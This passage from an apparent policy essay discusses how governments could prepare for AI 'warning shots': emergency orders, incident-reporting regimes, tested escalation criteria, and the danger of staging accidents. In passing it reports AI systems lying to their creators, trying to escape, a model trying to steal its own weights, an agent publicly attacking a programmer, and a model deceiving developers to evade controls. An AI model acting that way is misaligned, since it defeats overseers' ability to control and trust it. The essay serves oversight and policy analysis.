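The legal tool was also a poor fit. The complete shutdown was a side effect of a rule about foreigners, so a company that could reliably check its users' nationality might comply with the next such order and keep serving Americans. An order that covers foreign employees could still seriously disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers if officials applied it to unreleased models. Nobody has tested whether officials could keep such an order in place for long.

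Officials also had a specific problem to review in June, which gave them a reason to lift the order once they were satisfied. A pause that lasts until researchers know how to control superintelligence would have no foreseeable end, and the pressure to end it would grow every month. The June order shows that the US government can impose a temporary measure to give lawmakers time to pass a law, but it is weak evidence that the government could sustain restraint for years.

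### What preparation is worth

Preparing before a warning shot can make the response faster. Legislators can draft an emergency law, companies can start reporting incidents, and governments can agree on what would make them act.

The value of this depends on how much time is left. Suppose incidents alarming enough to prompt restraint happen at random, once every two years on average. An incident is useful only if it comes early enough for the response to finish before the point of no return. The table gives the chance of at least one useful incident for two cases: the response takes 14 months, or preparation has cut it to four months.

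| Time until the point of no return | 14-month response | 4-month response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 28% |
| 3 years | 60% | 74% |
| 6 years | 91% | 94% |

The inputs are invented, and the percentages are too high because they assume that every such incident leads to restraint. The pattern is more reliable than the numbers. Preparation makes little difference if takeoff is slow, but an incident may be useless without it if takeoff is fast.

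Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, has already set out a detailed plan for the United States that borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. It might include the claim that the model can't help someone without security training find and exploit software flaws.

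Ortega then defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in that document. The company would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, whereas the kill switch bill allows 15 days. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

The definition is clever because it doesn't depend on harm. Amazon's discovery in June would presumably have counted, since it undermined any claim that Fable 5's safeguards worked. But companies would write the claims themselves, so they could report less by promising less, unless the agency rejected vague documents. The plan also covers only publicly released models. Ortega notes that companies could write similar documents for models they use internally, and after July that looks essential.

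Having the power to act on a report matters much more than getting it 14 days sooner. Most of the delay comes from reaching political agreement and passing laws, and an agency that already had emergency powers could skip both steps. Those powers would need limits, such as an expiry date that only legislators could extend, to avoid the kind of backlash American health officials faced during the Covid-19 pandemic.

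### Testing the triggers on real incidents

Agreed triggers are useful only if they go off at the right time. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (April 2026) tested this for AI in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They drew up eight criteria, based partly on rules in public health and finance, for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They then worked through ten incidents step by step, asking what the criteria would have led officials to do and on what evidence. They also varied the details of each incident to see when the answer would change.

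| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate, because countries must coordinate | A spying campaign that used Claude, mass-produced sexual deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, Russian influence campaigns, and propaganda planted where AI models would learn from it |
| Alert, to share information or offer help | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
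| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an identifiable role, but poorly for harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation looks like an international emergency, and the problem has no starting date. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating it as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and raising an alarm when the figure exceeds it.

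They also found four flaws in existing rules, mainly the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI.

The rules' most serious flaw in responding to a warning shot is that they mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By contrast, a country has to report a single case of smallpox to the WHO, whatever happens to the patient. Gomez and colleagues want a similar rule for AI that would apply when a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, when its weights leak, or when its developer loses control of it. The July break-in would probably have met the last condition at once, though it injured nobody. The only trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

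The second flaw is that officials have to judge each incident separately. At its peak, xAI's Grok model was producing about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour, but a single image might be rated as moderate harm. European financial rules already require banks to treat computer failures with the same cause as one incident. A similar rule for AI would have grouped the summer's break-ins by several companies' models into one larger incident.

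Some thresholds are also hard to use. The EU's law refers to breaches of fundamental rights, which a company can't easily detect in its data. SB 53's threshold is clear but very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, as the ChatGPT figures illustrate, the rules are designed for separate events and provide no way to handle a continuing condition.

The test also exposes a weakness in the proposed criteria. The first requires that AI was a cause, and the ricin plot was excluded partly because nobody had confirmed that it was. A pandemic that somebody created with AI help could fail the same criterion for months, when speed mattered most. Issuing alerts when AI involvement is only suspected would catch more such cases but also cause more false alarms. The criteria also follow existing legal exemptions, so military AI is excluded almost immediately,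 however dangerous it is.

Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria would fail. The people who wrote the criteria also judged the results, and another group might classify some of the incidents differently. Even perfect criteria would only identify which incidents were serious. Governments would still have to decide beforehand how to respond.

Gomez and colleagues also point out that AI developers usually see the first signs of danger but have the least reason to report them, while the people who might see the resulting harm don't know what caused it. This is a strong argument for compulsory reporting. Outside assessors working inside the companies help, but Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment, which shows how much a company can still keep from the public.

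### Preparing without exaggerating

People who prepare for a shock may start to want one. Someone who has a bill ready and believes millions of lives depend on it will be tempted to describe an ambiguous laboratory result as proof, and might do so without noticing. Some critics already think AI companies' reports of misaligned models are exaggerated, and some safety researchers worry that people will stop listening if too many warnings turn out to be weak.

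That last worry may be overstated for honest mistakes, since South Carolina's needless hurricane evacuation did little to discourage people from evacuating the next time. A campaigner who inflated the evidence would lose much more trust than a forecaster whose reasonable prediction turned out wrong.

People who believe that only deaths or huge losses will move the public, as many in this debate do, may be tempted to let a limited disaster happen. A tester might leave an agent less securely contained than usual, thinking that an escape would be instructive. A researcher might find a dangerous flaw and keep quiet until someone had exploited it. Both would be risking the safety of people who hadn't agreed to it. It would also be a poor risk even for their own purposes, because an incident does good only if every step succeeds, from attribution to timely restraint. If what they had done became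 known, opponents would use it to discredit real warnings for years.

Demonstrations differ from staged accidents and can be very useful. Anthropic's test in which Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights was artificial, and the company said so. A reasonable rule is that a warning is legitimate if it would still be persuasive once everyone knew exactly how it came about. Controlled experiments can meet this standard, unlike staged accidents. Triggers that governments agree on in advance also help, because they make it harder for campaigners to exaggerate an incident and for companies to play it down.

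People who expect a warning shot may do nothing but wait for it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010, people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Both have since happened in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as a collective shrug. They reject the strategy of "doing nothing and praying for a minor catastrophe that wakes people up". They argue that an alarm can even make people less active if everyone assumes that a clearer one will follow or that somebody else has heard it and will deal with the problem.

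Waiting for more evidence can be reasonable. Dario Amodei once said that much more significant action on AI might eventually be justified, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Legislators who share this view should say what evidence would be enough, because otherwise they can always ask for more. They can also prepare while they wait. A reporting duty and a drafted emergency order impose little burden, and both would be worth having even if AI turned out to be only moderately dangerous.

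Having a plan ready can also give legislators an excuse not to act when someone asks them to. One remedy is to add a deadline to the trigger. For example, a law could limit training after a serious loss of control, or at the end of 2027 if developers had not by then shown independent assessors that they could contain their most capable models.
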